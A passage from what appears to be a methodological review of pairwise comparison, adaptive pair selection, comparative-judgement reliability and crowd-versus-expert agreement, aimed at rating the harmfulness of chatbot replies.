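*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) compares a set of judgements to an electrical circuit. Each comparison is a resistor, and the uncertainty about how two items compare grows with the resistance between them. Resistance adds up along a chain of comparisons and falls when there are extra routes between the two items. In the paper's setting, a person says how many times better one item is than another, and every answer is equally precise. Under these conditions, the single question that most reduces the uncertainty about two items is always a direct comparison of them.

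That advice fails for easy choices between distant items. If everyone finds the most harmful reply worse than the least harmful one, the votes show only that the distance is large. It is better to measure a long distance in moderate steps, using the items in between. For a fixed number of votes, the most precise step size $d$ is the one that maximises $d^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the higher item wins. This step is about 2.4, at which the higher item wins 92% of the time.

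### Active ranking with confidence intervals

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, describe a method that needs neither Bradley–Terry scores nor close pairs. It ranks items by average win rate, which is the chance of beating a random opponent from the rest of the set:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}$$

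Suppose a researcher wants to find the ten most harmful of 100 replies. In each round, the program compares every undecided reply with a random opponent and updates its share of wins. A reply joins the top group when its share is far enough above the eleventh-place reply's, and the bottom group when its share is far enough below the tenth-place reply's. The program then stops testing that reply, though it can still serve as an opponent, and adjusts the two cutoff places for the remaining replies. It finishes when every reply is in a group.

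After $t$ rounds, "far enough" means a margin of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log(125\,n\log(1.12t)/\delta)}{t}}$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the researcher accepts, such as 5%. The margin is wider than an ordinary confidence interval partly because the program checks the results after every round. With an ordinary interval, frequent checking would give a lucky streak many chances to cross the line.

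The number of rounds a reply needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its gap to the boundary. With 100 replies and a $\delta$ of 5%, a reply with a gap of 0.3 needs about 2,600 rounds, and one with a gap of 0.1 needs about 23,600. That is too many rounds for any crowd study. Narrower margins would reduce the number, but the researcher would lose the guarantee, which has to hold for any set of win rates.

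The same rule shows when adaptive selection is useful. Suppose 90 of the 100 replies have a gap of 0.3 and the other ten have a gap of 0.05. Giving every reply as many comparisons as the hardest ones need would take eight times as many comparisons as dropping the easy replies early. If all 100 had a gap of 0.05, dropping replies early would save almost nothing. Adaptive selection therefore saves the most comparisons when the researcher wants only the top few items, or when the items are unevenly spaced. It saves far fewer in a full ranking of evenly spaced items, because every item has close neighbours on both sides.

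Heckel and colleagues also prove that, when choices are noisy, assuming the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The reduction can be larger when choices are almost deterministic. A researcher who doubts that harm can be ranked on a single scale therefore loses little, at least in theory, by using win rates. But win rates can't resolve every cycle. In the earlier example of three replies that each beat one other by two to one, all three have an average win rate of 50%, so the program would probably never stop.

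### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of comparisons, which is easy to plan but ignores how clear the results are. A researcher can also stop comparing an item once its standard error is small enough. Some items may never reach that point, so this rule also needs a maximum number of comparisons.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek add a tolerance for near-ties. Their program stops when it estimates at most a 10% chance that the current leader is more than 5% worse than the best option. It also stops at a limit of two comparisons per option beyond the starting set.

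In simulations with 11 or 15 options, this rule saved between 11% and 36% of the extra comparisons on average. When the rule itself ended the search, the leading option was more than 5% worse than the best one in at most 9.5% of cases, close to the intended limit of 10%. Staying within that limit depends on a sensible assumption about noise. When the researchers set the program to assume more consistent answers, the failure rate rose to more than 17% in the noisiest simulations.

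### Three tests from 2026

Three recent tests measured how much adaptive selection helps, and none used human judges. In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare search results to find and rank the ten most relevant of 100 documents. The score, from 0 to 100, is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. The active method runs small tournaments and concentrates later comparisons on the likely winners.

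The model often chose a document because of its position in the question, and reversing the order changed its choice for 20.6% of pairs. The researchers therefore tried asking about each pair twice, once in each order, and also tried asking only once, in a random order.

| Calls to the model | Best sort, both orders | Active method, both orders | Best sort, one random order | Active method, one random order |
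|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 55.9 | 61.4 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 30.1 | 56.1 | 65.8 |
| 300 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 68.0 |
| 500 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 68.7 | 68.0 |

At 300 calls, the active method leads by almost 10 points when each pair is judged in both orders, but this lead disappears when each pair takes only one call. The results are consistent because 300 calls in both orders cover 150 pairs, as do 150 calls in one order, where the lead is also almost 10 points. With very few comparisons, the active method hasn't finished its first tournaments, and its ranking can be worse than that of the keyword search that supplied the documents, which scored about 49. With many comparisons, a sort can finish and catch up. The active method is therefore most useful between these extremes, at roughly one to two comparisons per document in this test.

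In *PARWiS*, Bhandari (2026) tested even smaller budgets of 40, 60 or 80 comparisons to find the best of 20 items. Bhandari simulated the answers from artificial scores in one dataset and from people's average ratings of jokes and films in the others. PARWiS first links the items with 19 comparisons, then keeps choosing the pair whose answer would change the ranking most.

PARWiS found the best item in 46.7% of runs with the jokes and with the artificial scores, but in only 16.7% with the films. Much of this difference is because the top two films were harder to tell apart. The best film would win only about 53% of its comparisons with the second best, while the best joke would win about 81%. Choosing pairs at random found the best item in 0% to 6.7% of runs, compared with 5% for a blind guess.

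That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of choosing pairs well. If the best joke beats even its closest rival 81% of the time, counting wins over 80 random comparisons should do much better than guessing, so the random method may also have picked its winner badly. PARWiS's success rate was exactly the same with 40 comparisons as with 80, which may indicate a fault in the program, because twice as much data should normally help. Each result comes from only 30 runs.

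Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's simulations provide a fairer test, because every method began with the same comparisons. Their method, ALEC, ranks the options again after each answer, then compares the leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with. To find the best of 15 options, ALEC started with 15 random comparisons and added 30 more, using 45 of the 105 possible pairs. It found the best option in 85.9% of runs at low noise, 75.2% at medium noise and 65.2% at high noise, compared with 85.5%, 76.1% and 67.5% using all 105 pairs.

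Results with 30 total comparisons show the source of the gain. The "fixed order" method also concentrates comparisons on the leader, but it keeps the ranking from the starting comparisons.

| Noise | Random pairs | Fixed order | ALEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.2% | 79.9% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 61.4% | 66.5% | 68.2% |
| High | 43.8% | 49.9% | 56.0% |

At low and medium noise, most of the improvement over random pairs came from concentrating on likely winners, and updating the ranking added about 2 percentage points. Updating added more at high noise, probably because the first ranking was wrong more often. With only seven options, updating made almost no difference. A design meant to measure all 15 scores accurately found the best option 77.5%, 60.6% and 47.9% of the time at low, medium and high noise, little better than random pairs.

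These results differ partly because the tests differ in budget, noise and the strength of the alternative. In all three, the goal was to find the top items, where adaptive selection should help most. In Maystre and Grossglauser's sushi test, where the goal was a full ranking, choosing pairs by uncertainty was no better than repeated sorting after about 1,000 comparisons. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's figures also come from answers that include how much better one option is, so a crowd making simple choices would need more comparisons to provide the same information.

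### Adaptive comparison in exam marking

Education researchers have more experience of using adaptive selection with people. In adaptive comparative judgement, a program selects pairs of students' work with similar estimated scores, and teachers or examiners choose the better piece in each pair. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the method's first large trial, part of a project called e-scape. Twenty-eight judges, mostly teachers, compared 357 digital portfolios of school design work.

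The program chose the first pairs at random. For the rest of the first four rounds, it used the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs competitors with the same number of wins. It then estimated scores and looked for pairs whose scores differed by about 0.67, which gave one portfolio roughly 2-to-1 odds of winning. Such a pair gives 90% as much information as two equal portfolios, and the judges found it manageable to choose between them. They made 3,416 comparisons, about 5% of the possible pairs.

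The trial reported a reliability of 0.95. This figure is the scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - \text{MSE}}{SD^2}$$

$SD$ is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the e-scape trial, the standard deviation was 4.45 times the typical standard error, so the reliability was $1 - 1/4.45^2 = 0.95$.

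*Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a similar reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners. Alastair Pollitt, who developed the adaptive method, claimed that it could reach 0.94 after about 13 comparisons per piece of work. A meta-analysis cited in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm* (Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, 2022) found that reaching 0.90 without this kind of adaptive selection takes about 37 comparisons per piece.

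### High reliability from random answers

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 even when the answers are random. The reliability should be 0, because random answers contain no information about quality.

For example, suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges choose at random. After four rounds, 1 in 16 essays has won every time, however the program chose the pairs. With random pairs, this lucky essay's opponents have won an average of 1.5 of their four comparisons, since each lost to it and won half of the other three. With Swiss pairing, its opponents have won an average of 2.25, because it met essays with increasingly good records. In the Bradley–Terry model, beating stronger opponents raises an essay's score more, so Swiss pairing puts the lucky essay further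 above average. Unlucky essays end up further below average for the same reason.

Later rounds do little to correct this, because the program keeps pairing lucky essays with other lucky ones and unlucky essays with other unlucky ones. Judges rarely see a pair that could contradict the early results. Their votes give little information about the distance between the two groups, just as votes on neighbouring replies gave little information about the two ends of the scale.

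Suppose the typical standard error is 0.5. If the essays are identical, the estimated scores should also have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which gives a reliability of 0. If adaptive pairing raises that standard deviation to 1.2 while the standard error stays the same, the formula gives 0.83. Pairing items with similar estimates can also reduce the standard error, which raises the calculated reliability further.

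Verhavert and colleagues point out that the order may suffer less than the scores, so the problem is more serious for an exam that turns scores into grades than for one that only needs a ranking. Someone who needs only the order could still trust the ranking too much. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, cite earlier findings that the statistic can also be too high when raters have different ideas of quality, as Ana and Carla do, or when the items vary little in quality.

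### Evidence from human judges

If a scale has a reliability of 0.95, a second scale made in the same way by different judges should correlate with it at about 0.95. Kimbell describes a test of this by the International Baccalaureate, which runs school exams, and the company that ran the software. Two sets of judges ranked the same essays on the theory of knowledge. The reported reliability was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64.

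The inflation was small in two studies of mathematics assessment that used the same software, though it was large for the essays. The reported reliabilities for mathematics were around 0.9, and the correlations between separate groups of judges were 0.86 and 0.87. Judges may agree more about mathematics, in which case early luck would affect the scores less.

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes another experiment, in which Bramley and Vitello compared adaptive and random pairing on 150 English essays from a national exam for 16-year-olds, with separate examiners for each method. Adaptive pairing gave a reported reliability of 0.97. The researchers then used a full set of comparisons between some of the essays to measure how far the scale had stretched, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 0.84. Random pairing gave 0.72.

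The corrected figure still favours adaptive pairing, although different examiners may account for some of the gap. However, the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with other measures of the students. Adaptive pairing may therefore have made the scale more reliable without making it any more valid.

### Replies and remedies

Pollitt responded to the early criticism by arguing that simulations should use a realistic spread of quality, which he took from previous adaptive studies. Bramley and Vitello objected, rightly it seems, that this was circular, because adaptive pairing could have inflated the spread in those studies too.

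The software team later accepted that the problem was real. According to Kimbell, its researchers Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated judgements of 100 items, varying the spread of quality and the gap between paired items. The inflation of reliability was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. But with highly consistent judges, adaptive pairing reached the same true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

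They recommended pairing items at least 1.5 to 2.5 apart instead of 0.67, and not trusting the reliability figure until each item has had enough comparisons, which takes at least 15 rounds for a gap of 1.5 and 12 for a gap of 2.5. A vote on a pair 2.5 apart gives only 28% as much information as a vote on two equal items (see the earlier table), but wider gaps link distant parts of the scale better.

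Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and agreed that removing the inflation would take 15 rounds. He also asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble, since random pairs give a trustworthy figure and only take longer. Kimbell answered that researchers can use more or less of it as needed. Kimbell's university created the method, and *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, which assures users that the results are now "both efficient and genuinely reliable", is a post on RM Compare's own blog. The inflation will probably be a bigger problem for a crowd judging harm than for teachers, because untrained raters are likely to be less consistent.

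Verhavert and colleagues instead compare new items only with a reference set whose scores are already fixed. They first build this set using pairs that do not depend on earlier answers. The program compares a new item with one from the middle of the set, estimates its score, and then chooses the reference item closest to that estimate for the next comparison. A lucky win can change the new item's score, but it can't spread out the other scores. The researchers report that this was more efficient than their non-adaptive method, with no loss of accuracy and no increase in the spread of scores.

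This could suit a company that regularly tests new replies to similar questions. The company could build a scale from 140 replies, the size of the reference set in one of Verhavert and colleagues' studies, and place each new reply on it with a few comparisons. Any mistakes in the reference set would affect the position of every new reply.

### Two independent groups of raters

The most direct check, which exposed the problem with the theory of knowledge essays, is to divide the raters randomly into two groups and give both groups the same items. Each group has its own adaptive procedure, which starts from scratch and uses only that group's answers. Researchers then correlate the two groups' scores. If raters answer at random, the correlation will be around 0, however high the scale separation reliability is.

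The groups must be kept separate from the first comparison onward. Splitting the votes from a single adaptive run afterwards is a weaker check, because each half's answers helped choose the pairs for the other half. Even with separate groups, a high correlation between their results can't rule out a shared bias.

Splitting the raters also halves the number of votes behind each scale, which makes each scale less reliable than one based on all the votes. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the two halves correlate at $r$, the estimated reliability of the combined scale is $2r/(1+r)$, so a correlation of 0.64 corresponds to 0.78. This assumes that the two groups are equally good and that the researchers combine their results after both have finished.

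When the goal is to find the ten most harmful of 100 replies, counting how many replies appear in both groups' top tens is more useful than correlating all the scores. Two random lists of ten would share one reply on average.

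## Democracy and welfare rules: a test against expert codings

Honaker and colleagues designed their crowd sorting method to measure how generous American states are to people on welfare. They first tested it by ranking countries by how democratic they are, because political scientists have measured that many times. In both tests, they compared the untrained raters' ranking with an expert coding, in which specialists turn documents into numbers by fixed rules.

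### Judging a quality without defining it

In a 1964 obscenity case, US Supreme Court Justice Stewart gave up trying to define obscene material but added, "I know it when I see it". Honaker and colleagues take this line, which people often quote as a joke about subjective judgement, as an experienced judge's literal claim that he could decide one case without writing rules for every possible case. They argue that words such as "democracy" and "generosity" had an everyday meaning before scholars defined them, and that this meaning is why scholars study them.

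Comparing a pair is even less demanding than the judgement Stewart made, because raters need no private threshold. But the researchers limit the argument to words in everyday use. "Anocracy", a political scientists' term for governments between democracy and autocracy, has no everyday meaning. The researchers also don't expect anyone to put a long list in order unaided.

They think an expert coding measures many things close to the concept very accurately, while the crowd measures the concept itself, but weakly. They expect repetition to make up for this weakness, but it can do so only if the weakness is random error.

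They also treat raters as research assistants doing small coding tasks, not as survey respondents, so the crowd doesn't have to represent the public. This works if "generous" means much the same to everyone, but if people on the left and right use the word differently, the ranking depends on who takes part. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* warns that labellers' identities may systematically affect their answers, and recommends collecting demographic information whatever the task.

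### Eleven countries with their names hidden

The Polity project scores countries from -10, for a hereditary monarchy, to +10, for a consolidated democracy. Honaker and colleagues drew one country at random from each two-point step of this scale. From least to most democratic, the eleven countries were Qatar, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Tunisia, Chad, Burkina Faso, Djibouti, Nigeria, Liberia, Indonesia and Hungary.

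Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read three paragraphs about each country in a pair and chose the more democratic one. The paragraphs came from Freedom House reports and mainly covered recent elections, the division of power and the freedom to form parties. Freedom House also publishes its own ratings of political freedom. The researchers replaced the countries' names with "Country A" and "Country B" so that raters couldn't rely on what they already knew.

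Each task paid $2 and contained two pairs from the study and the same control pair, Chile and Azerbaijan. The researchers accepted either answer to the control pair, but they looked for people who did several tasks and kept changing their answer to it. This catches some people who click at random, though not those who do only one task, without excluding anyone for an unusual view of democracy.

The crowd judged all 55 pairs nine times each, making 495 judgements. The share of individual judgements that matched Polity's order depended on the group of raters:

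| Raters | Judgements matching Polity |
|---|---|
| Any country | 57.1% |
| United States only | 69.4% |
| "Master" workers with a long record of similar tasks | 71.4% |

The first figure is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Master workers did slightly better than ordinary American raters, but they cost more and took much longer to recruit, so the researchers mostly used ordinary American raters in later rounds.

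The majority matched Polity on 43 of the 55 pairs. The correlation between full counting and Polity is 0.85 in the paper's text but 0.79 in its correlation chart, which gives 0.85 as the correlation between Polity and Freedom House's ratings. A later sentence in the text has asterisks where the number should be. Ranking the countries again from the published vote shares gives about 0.78, so 0.79 is probably correct.

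The difference matters because Honaker and colleagues use the 0.85 to argue that the crowd agrees with Polity as well as another expert scale does. Full counting gives 0.79, slightly below that level, though eleven countries are too few to distinguish the two figures.

The researchers also fitted Thurstone's model to the individual votes, allowing for raters who clicked at random. The fitted scale correlated with Polity at 0.91. They attribute the improvement to the extra information in how much raters disagreed. That is reasonable in principle, but the published vote shares suggest a smaller gain, so the 0.91 needs some caution. Each country's average vote share, which largely determines its place in such a fit, correlates with its place in the Polity order at only about 0.82. The fit may have used votes missing from the published shares, or the researchers may have raised the correlation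 by fixing the positions of the two end countries in advance.

Burkina Faso was the clearest exception. About 90% of raters judged it more democratic than Djibouti and about 80% judged it more democratic than Hungary, although both have higher Polity scores. With majorities that large, more votes would probably not correct the crowd's order. The raters' only information came from the extracts, which may have made Burkina Faso look more democratic than its Polity score does.

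The choice of extracts may have affected the whole ranking. Freedom House wrote the texts, yet full counting correlated less with Freedom House's ratings (0.73) than with Polity's (0.79). Honaker and colleagues attribute this to their choice of paragraphs about elections and parties, which Polity emphasises, while Freedom House gives more weight to rights. They regard the difference as a sign that raters responded to what they read.

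### Nine states' welfare rules

American states set their own rules about what people must do to keep receiving payments from Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a welfare programme. To measure how generous these rules were, Honaker and colleagues identified 218 variables, such as whether chronically ill people can be excused from working. Four experts took eight months to read the rules and code them for every state.

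The team then combined the variables with an item response model, a method from educational testing. Stronger students are more likely to answer each question correctly, and the model estimates each student's ability and how well each question separates stronger students from weaker ones. Here, states take the place of students and rules take the place of questions. One rule, for example, is whether a state counts English classes towards the hours of work it requires. Lenient states accept many such activities, while the strictest count only work itself.

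The researchers tested the crowd on nine states spaced roughly evenly along this scale. From strictest to most lenient, they were Arizona, Florida, South Dakota, Virginia, Colorado, Minnesota, Delaware, Vermont and New Jersey. American raters read whom each state's rule covered, how many hours it required and which activities counted, then chose the more "generous or lenient" state. The researchers removed two raters who answered the control pair inconsistently and worked much faster than everyone else.

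The paper reports five judgements on each of the 36 pairs, 180 in total, which cost $180 and took less than two hours. However, the published vote shares include 0.7 and 0.9, which five votes can't produce, and the paper mentions nine votes elsewhere. Nine votes per pair would make 324 judgements, so the reported time and cost may cover only part of the data.

Individual judgements matched the expert scale 63.3% of the time. The next table shows how well each ordering correlated with the expert scales in the two studies.

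| Ordering | Democracy | Welfare generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Quicksort | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Merge sort | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Bubble sort | 0.73 | 0.79 |

On average, quicksort needs about 28 of the 55 country pairs and 21 of the 36 state pairs, slightly more than half in each case. Using fewer comparisons reduced agreement with the experts only a little.

The contrast between two hours and eight months is not entirely fair, because the experts did much more. They covered every state and many kinds of rule, in a dataset that runs from 1996 to 2010. The crowd ranked nine states on one kind of rule in one year, the 2008 work requirements for people who had finished high school. Ranking all 50 states on that rule by quicksort would take about 260 pairs, or about $1,300 with five votes per pair at the same price. That is still cheap, but the ranking would have to be repeated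 for every other kind of rule and every other year.

Honaker and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier expert scale, which adds up the answers to 12 questions about work requirements. It correlated with their own expert scale at only 0.38, compared with 0.88 for the crowd's ratings. But the team that built the newer scale also chose the extracts and worded the raters' question, and the crowd's ratings correlated with the earlier scale at 0.21. The 0.88 therefore shows that the crowd agreed with one team's idea of generosity, not with experts in general.

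### From 63% agreement to a correlation of 0.88

A majority vote can match the experts more often than a single rater does. If nine independent raters each have a 63.3% chance of matching the experts on a pair, the majority will match about 80% of the time. In the study, the majority matched the expert scale on 29 of the 36 pairs, or 81%.

Most of the raters' disagreements with the experts were over states that the experts had placed close together. Grouping the published vote shares by distance in the expert order shows this.

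| Distance in the expert order | Pairs | Average share of votes matching the experts | Majorities matching the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 8 | 53% | 4 |
| 2 or 3 places | 13 | 62% | 10 |
| 4 or more places | 15 | 79% | 15 |

The crowd did little better than chance on pairs of states adjacent in the experts' ranking, but every majority agreed with the experts when the states were at least four places apart. The majorities that contradicted the experts had a limited effect on the crowd's ranking, because each state's position under full counting depends on eight pairs.

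Honaker and colleagues point out that how often individual raters agree with the experts doesn't alone determine whether the ranking will be good. If 63% of raters match the experts on each pair, the disagreement is random error, and the majority in a large enough crowd will be right on every pair. If all raters match the experts on the same 63% of pairs, the disagreement is shared bias, and the majority will be wrong on the other 37% however large the crowd is.

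The real votes contain some of both. Most of the reversed majorities were narrow enough to be chance. The main exception is New Jersey, which the experts rated the most lenient of the nine states. About 90% of raters judged Minnesota more generous than New Jersey, and about 80% chose Delaware over it. If nine raters chose at random, Minnesota would win by 8–1 or more only 2% of the time. New Jersey's misplacement also accounts for about 70% of the squared rank differences between the crowd's and the experts' orderings.

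One possible reason is that the expert scale rises with the number of activities a state accepts, while the raters could also see how many hours the state required. A state that accepts many activities but demands long hours may be lenient on the experts' scale but seem harsh to a rater. Neither judgement would be a mistake, because the experts and raters would be weighing two parts of a vague word differently, as Ana and Carla did with likelihood and severity.

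### What nine states and eleven countries can show

A correlation from nine items is very imprecise. The usual approximate 95% interval is 0.52 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.88, and 0.36 to 0.94 for the 0.79 from eleven countries. The study therefore gives good evidence that the crowd's order is related to the experts', but it can't establish whether the relationship is moderate or very strong. It also can't show that full counting is better than quicksort, or that quicksort is better than bubble sort.

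Choosing evenly spaced items probably raised the correlations as well. In the full set of states, many sit close together near the middle of the expert scale, where the crowd had the most trouble. An evenly spaced sample replaces some of those hard pairs with easy ones.

Most of the agreement with Polity in the full sample comes from telling undemocratic countries apart from democratic ones. Among the five least democratic countries (Qatar, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Tunisia and Chad), the crowd's majority choice matched Polity on four of the ten pairs, disagreed on five and was roughly even on one. Ranking these five only by their results against each other gives a correlation with Polity of about 0.1. Honaker and colleagues suggest that democracy may be harder to judge from descriptions of undemocratic countries, and that authoritarian governments may differ in kind, since some depend on one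 ruler, some on a party and some on the army. If so, a single scale may suit them badly.

The study also never ran a live sort. All 1,000 runs of each algorithm used the same stored votes, so they repeated the same raters' errors. A new crowd would add variation that these runs don't include.

### Party manifestos, one sentence at a time

In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test, using ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. It covered the 18,263 sentences in the 18 manifestos of Britain's three main parties at the six general elections from 1987 to 2010. Readers decided whether each sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither. They then scored economic sentences on a five-point scale from very left to very right, and social sentences on a similar scale from liberal to conservative. The researchers combined each manifesto's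 sentence scores to get its position.

Four to six experts, all political science faculty or graduate students, first coded every sentence. They often disagreed, and in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos all six agreed on the policy area of only about 35% of sentences. Their combined scores still gave sensible positions for whole manifestos, which correlated with independent expert surveys at 0.91 for economic policy and about 0.81 for social policy. Benoit and colleagues conclude that their experts "are really a small crowd".

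The crowd consisted of 1,488 workers from 49 countries, who made 215,107 judgements. The researchers compared the crowd's positions with the experts' using Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 only if the scores are equal, not merely in the same order. The coefficient was 0.95 for economic policy and 0.84 for social policy. The crowd also detected Labour's move to the right between 1987 and 1997. Workers used the ends of the scale less often than experts did, but the researchers found no systematic lean to the left or right.

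Part of this agreement came from selecting the workers. To join, a worker had to code correctly at least eight of ten test sentences on which all the experts had agreed. More test sentences appeared during the work, and anyone whose accuracy fell below 80% had to leave. Like other control questions, these may also have removed careful workers who read politics differently from the experts. The remaining crowd was also less varied than its size suggests, because 44 workers supplied over a quarter of all the judgements. Each of them coded more than 1,000 sentences, and four coded more than 5,000.

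Five judgements per sentence were enough because an average manifesto has about 1,000 sentences, so it received about 5,000 judgements. Benoit and colleagues warn that shorter documents would probably need more judgements per sentence. At the same rate, a chatbot reply of ten sentences would get only 50 judgements, and errors would be much less likely to cancel out.

In a second project, the researchers asked a crowd to find and score sentences about immigration in eight parties' manifestos from 2010. The work took five hours and cost $360. The resulting party positions correlated at 0.96 with an expert survey, although with only eight parties the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.99. The researchers repeated the exercise two months later, and the two sets of positions correlated at 0.93. The method therefore did well on both validity (agreement with the experts) and reliability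 (agreement between the two runs), although the second run wasn't fully independent, because 14 of its 48 workers had also taken part in the first.

A third project checked crowd scores against how speakers voted rather than against experts' opinions. Crowds read 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate on subsidies for coal mines, in six languages, and scored how far each speaker supported the subsidies. The scores perfectly separated the speakers who later voted for the subsidies from those who voted against them. Scores from different languages correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Speakers in such a debate usually try to make their position clear, so scoring their support is easier than judging a quality that a text reveals only indirectly.

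Carlson and Montgomery (2017), in *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, returned to pairwise comparison. Online workers compared political texts, and a statistical model turned their choices into a scale. They validated the method on advertisements for US Senate candidates and on State Department human rights reports. The reports are close to the democracy test because officials had gathered the facts and written them up before any rater saw them.

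### When the answer isn't in the text

In all these studies, experts or professional writers had already done part of the work. A rater comparing Chad with Tunisia didn't have to find out who controlled the courts or whether an election was fair, because the extract described the political system. *Experts, Coders, and Crowds* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2017) compared crowd answers with expert surveys on tasks of a kind common in political science, where people must find the relevant information as well as judge it. When a task required knowledge of the context and the concepts, the crowd's data differed substantially from the experts'.

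The crowd's practical advantages also shrank, because workers could cost more than experts when a project covered many countries, and there were too few of them to repeat the work easily. *Experts, Coders, and Crowds* argues that earlier studies had covered only a limited range of tasks, in which experts supply the text and the crowd codes it. Honaker and colleagues' design is of this kind.

Raters can struggle with complicated instructions even when the text contains everything they need. Benoit and colleagues avoided an established scheme with 56 policy categories because they thought it impossible to explain clearly to workers around the world. Even trained experts had applied it inconsistently. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem by asking one short question, but it doesn't help raters who lack the knowledge to answer it.

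A researcher could print the emergency rule for feverish babies beside the reply that omits it, much as the extracts gave raters the facts about each country. But someone with medical training would first have to notice the omission and decide that it matters.

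## What it means to match an expert rubric

The correlations of 0.79 and 0.88 in the previous section show that crowds ranked countries and states in roughly the same order as the experts. Besides ranking replies by harm, a company that wants to withhold harmful ones has to know how harmful each reply is and at what level of harm to withhold it.

### Four kinds of agreement

A crowd can match a panel of experts in four ways:

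- **Order:** they rank the replies alike.
- **Scores:** they give each reply the same number.
- **Cut-off:** they put the same replies on the acceptable side of a line.
- **Reasons:** they object to the same faults.

A crowd can agree with experts in one way but not in another. Suppose experts and a crowd each score five replies for harm on a scale from 1 to 7, and a company withholds any reply that scores 4 or more.

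| Reply | Experts' score | Crowd's score | Experts' verdict | Crowd's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4.6 | withhold | withhold |
| B | 6 | 3.8 | withhold | release |
| C | 5 | 3.1 | withhold | release |
| D | 3 | 1.9 | release | release |
| E | 2 | 1.4 | release | release |

The two orders are identical, so the Spearman correlation is 1, yet the crowd would release two replies that the experts would withhold. Conversely, if the crowd had scored A, B and C at 5, 6 and 7, every verdict would match the experts', but the correlation would fall to 0.6.

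Model judges can behave like the crowd in the table. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their model judge kept roughly the same order as three experts on two safety measures, with Spearman correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher out of 100. They therefore use it to rank AI models and not to measure absolute risk. The developers of a maternal health assistant, described in *MATRI* (2026), also use a model judge to compare versions of the assistant, but rely on clinicians for the final safety assessment.

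Agreement about a cut-off is easy to overstate. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts labelled 100 counselling dialogues harmful or not harmful, and the researchers counted a model's severity score of 2 or more out of 5 as "harmful". The model agreed with the experts 77.9% to 86.8% of the time, which the paper calls strong alignment. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.327 to 0.387. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 64% or more, probably because most of the dialogues were harmful. The physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed at a similar rate, 84.1%, on whether answers were correct, but their average kappa was 0.612.

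Reasons are the hardest to check. Two raters may both call the short fever reply harmful, one because it omits the emergency warning and the other because its tone is dismissive. They will disagree about a warm reply that omits the warning.

Asking experts for their reasons doesn't fully solve this. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored business proposals and later wrote down their criteria. The researchers edited a small language model to imitate each expert and counted how often it gave exactly the same score. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about their background lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points. The experts may not have scored by the rules they later described, although the model may also have been poor at using them.

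### The ceiling set by unreliable scores

Even a crowd that shared the experts' views exactly would not reach a correlation of 1, because both sets of scores contain random error. The expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{crowd}} \times R_{\text{experts}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation the two groups' scores would have without random error. Each $R$ is the reliability of one group's scores, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the replies. Random error lowers the observed correlation because it adds variation that the two groups' scores don't share.

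If the crowd's reliability is 0.64 and the experts' is 0.81, an underlying correlation of 1 produces an observed correlation of 1 × √0.64 × √0.81 = 0.72, and an underlying correlation of 0.9 produces about 0.65. Researchers can estimate the underlying correlation by dividing the observed one by 0.72, so an observed 0.6 implies about 0.83.

This correction gives too high a figure, sometimes above 1, if the estimated reliabilities are too low. It also assumes that the two groups' errors are unrelated. If the crowd and the experts both favour longer replies, their shared bias raises the observed correlation, and the corrected figure includes that increase as if it were real agreement. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations.

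### Experts who use the same rubric differently

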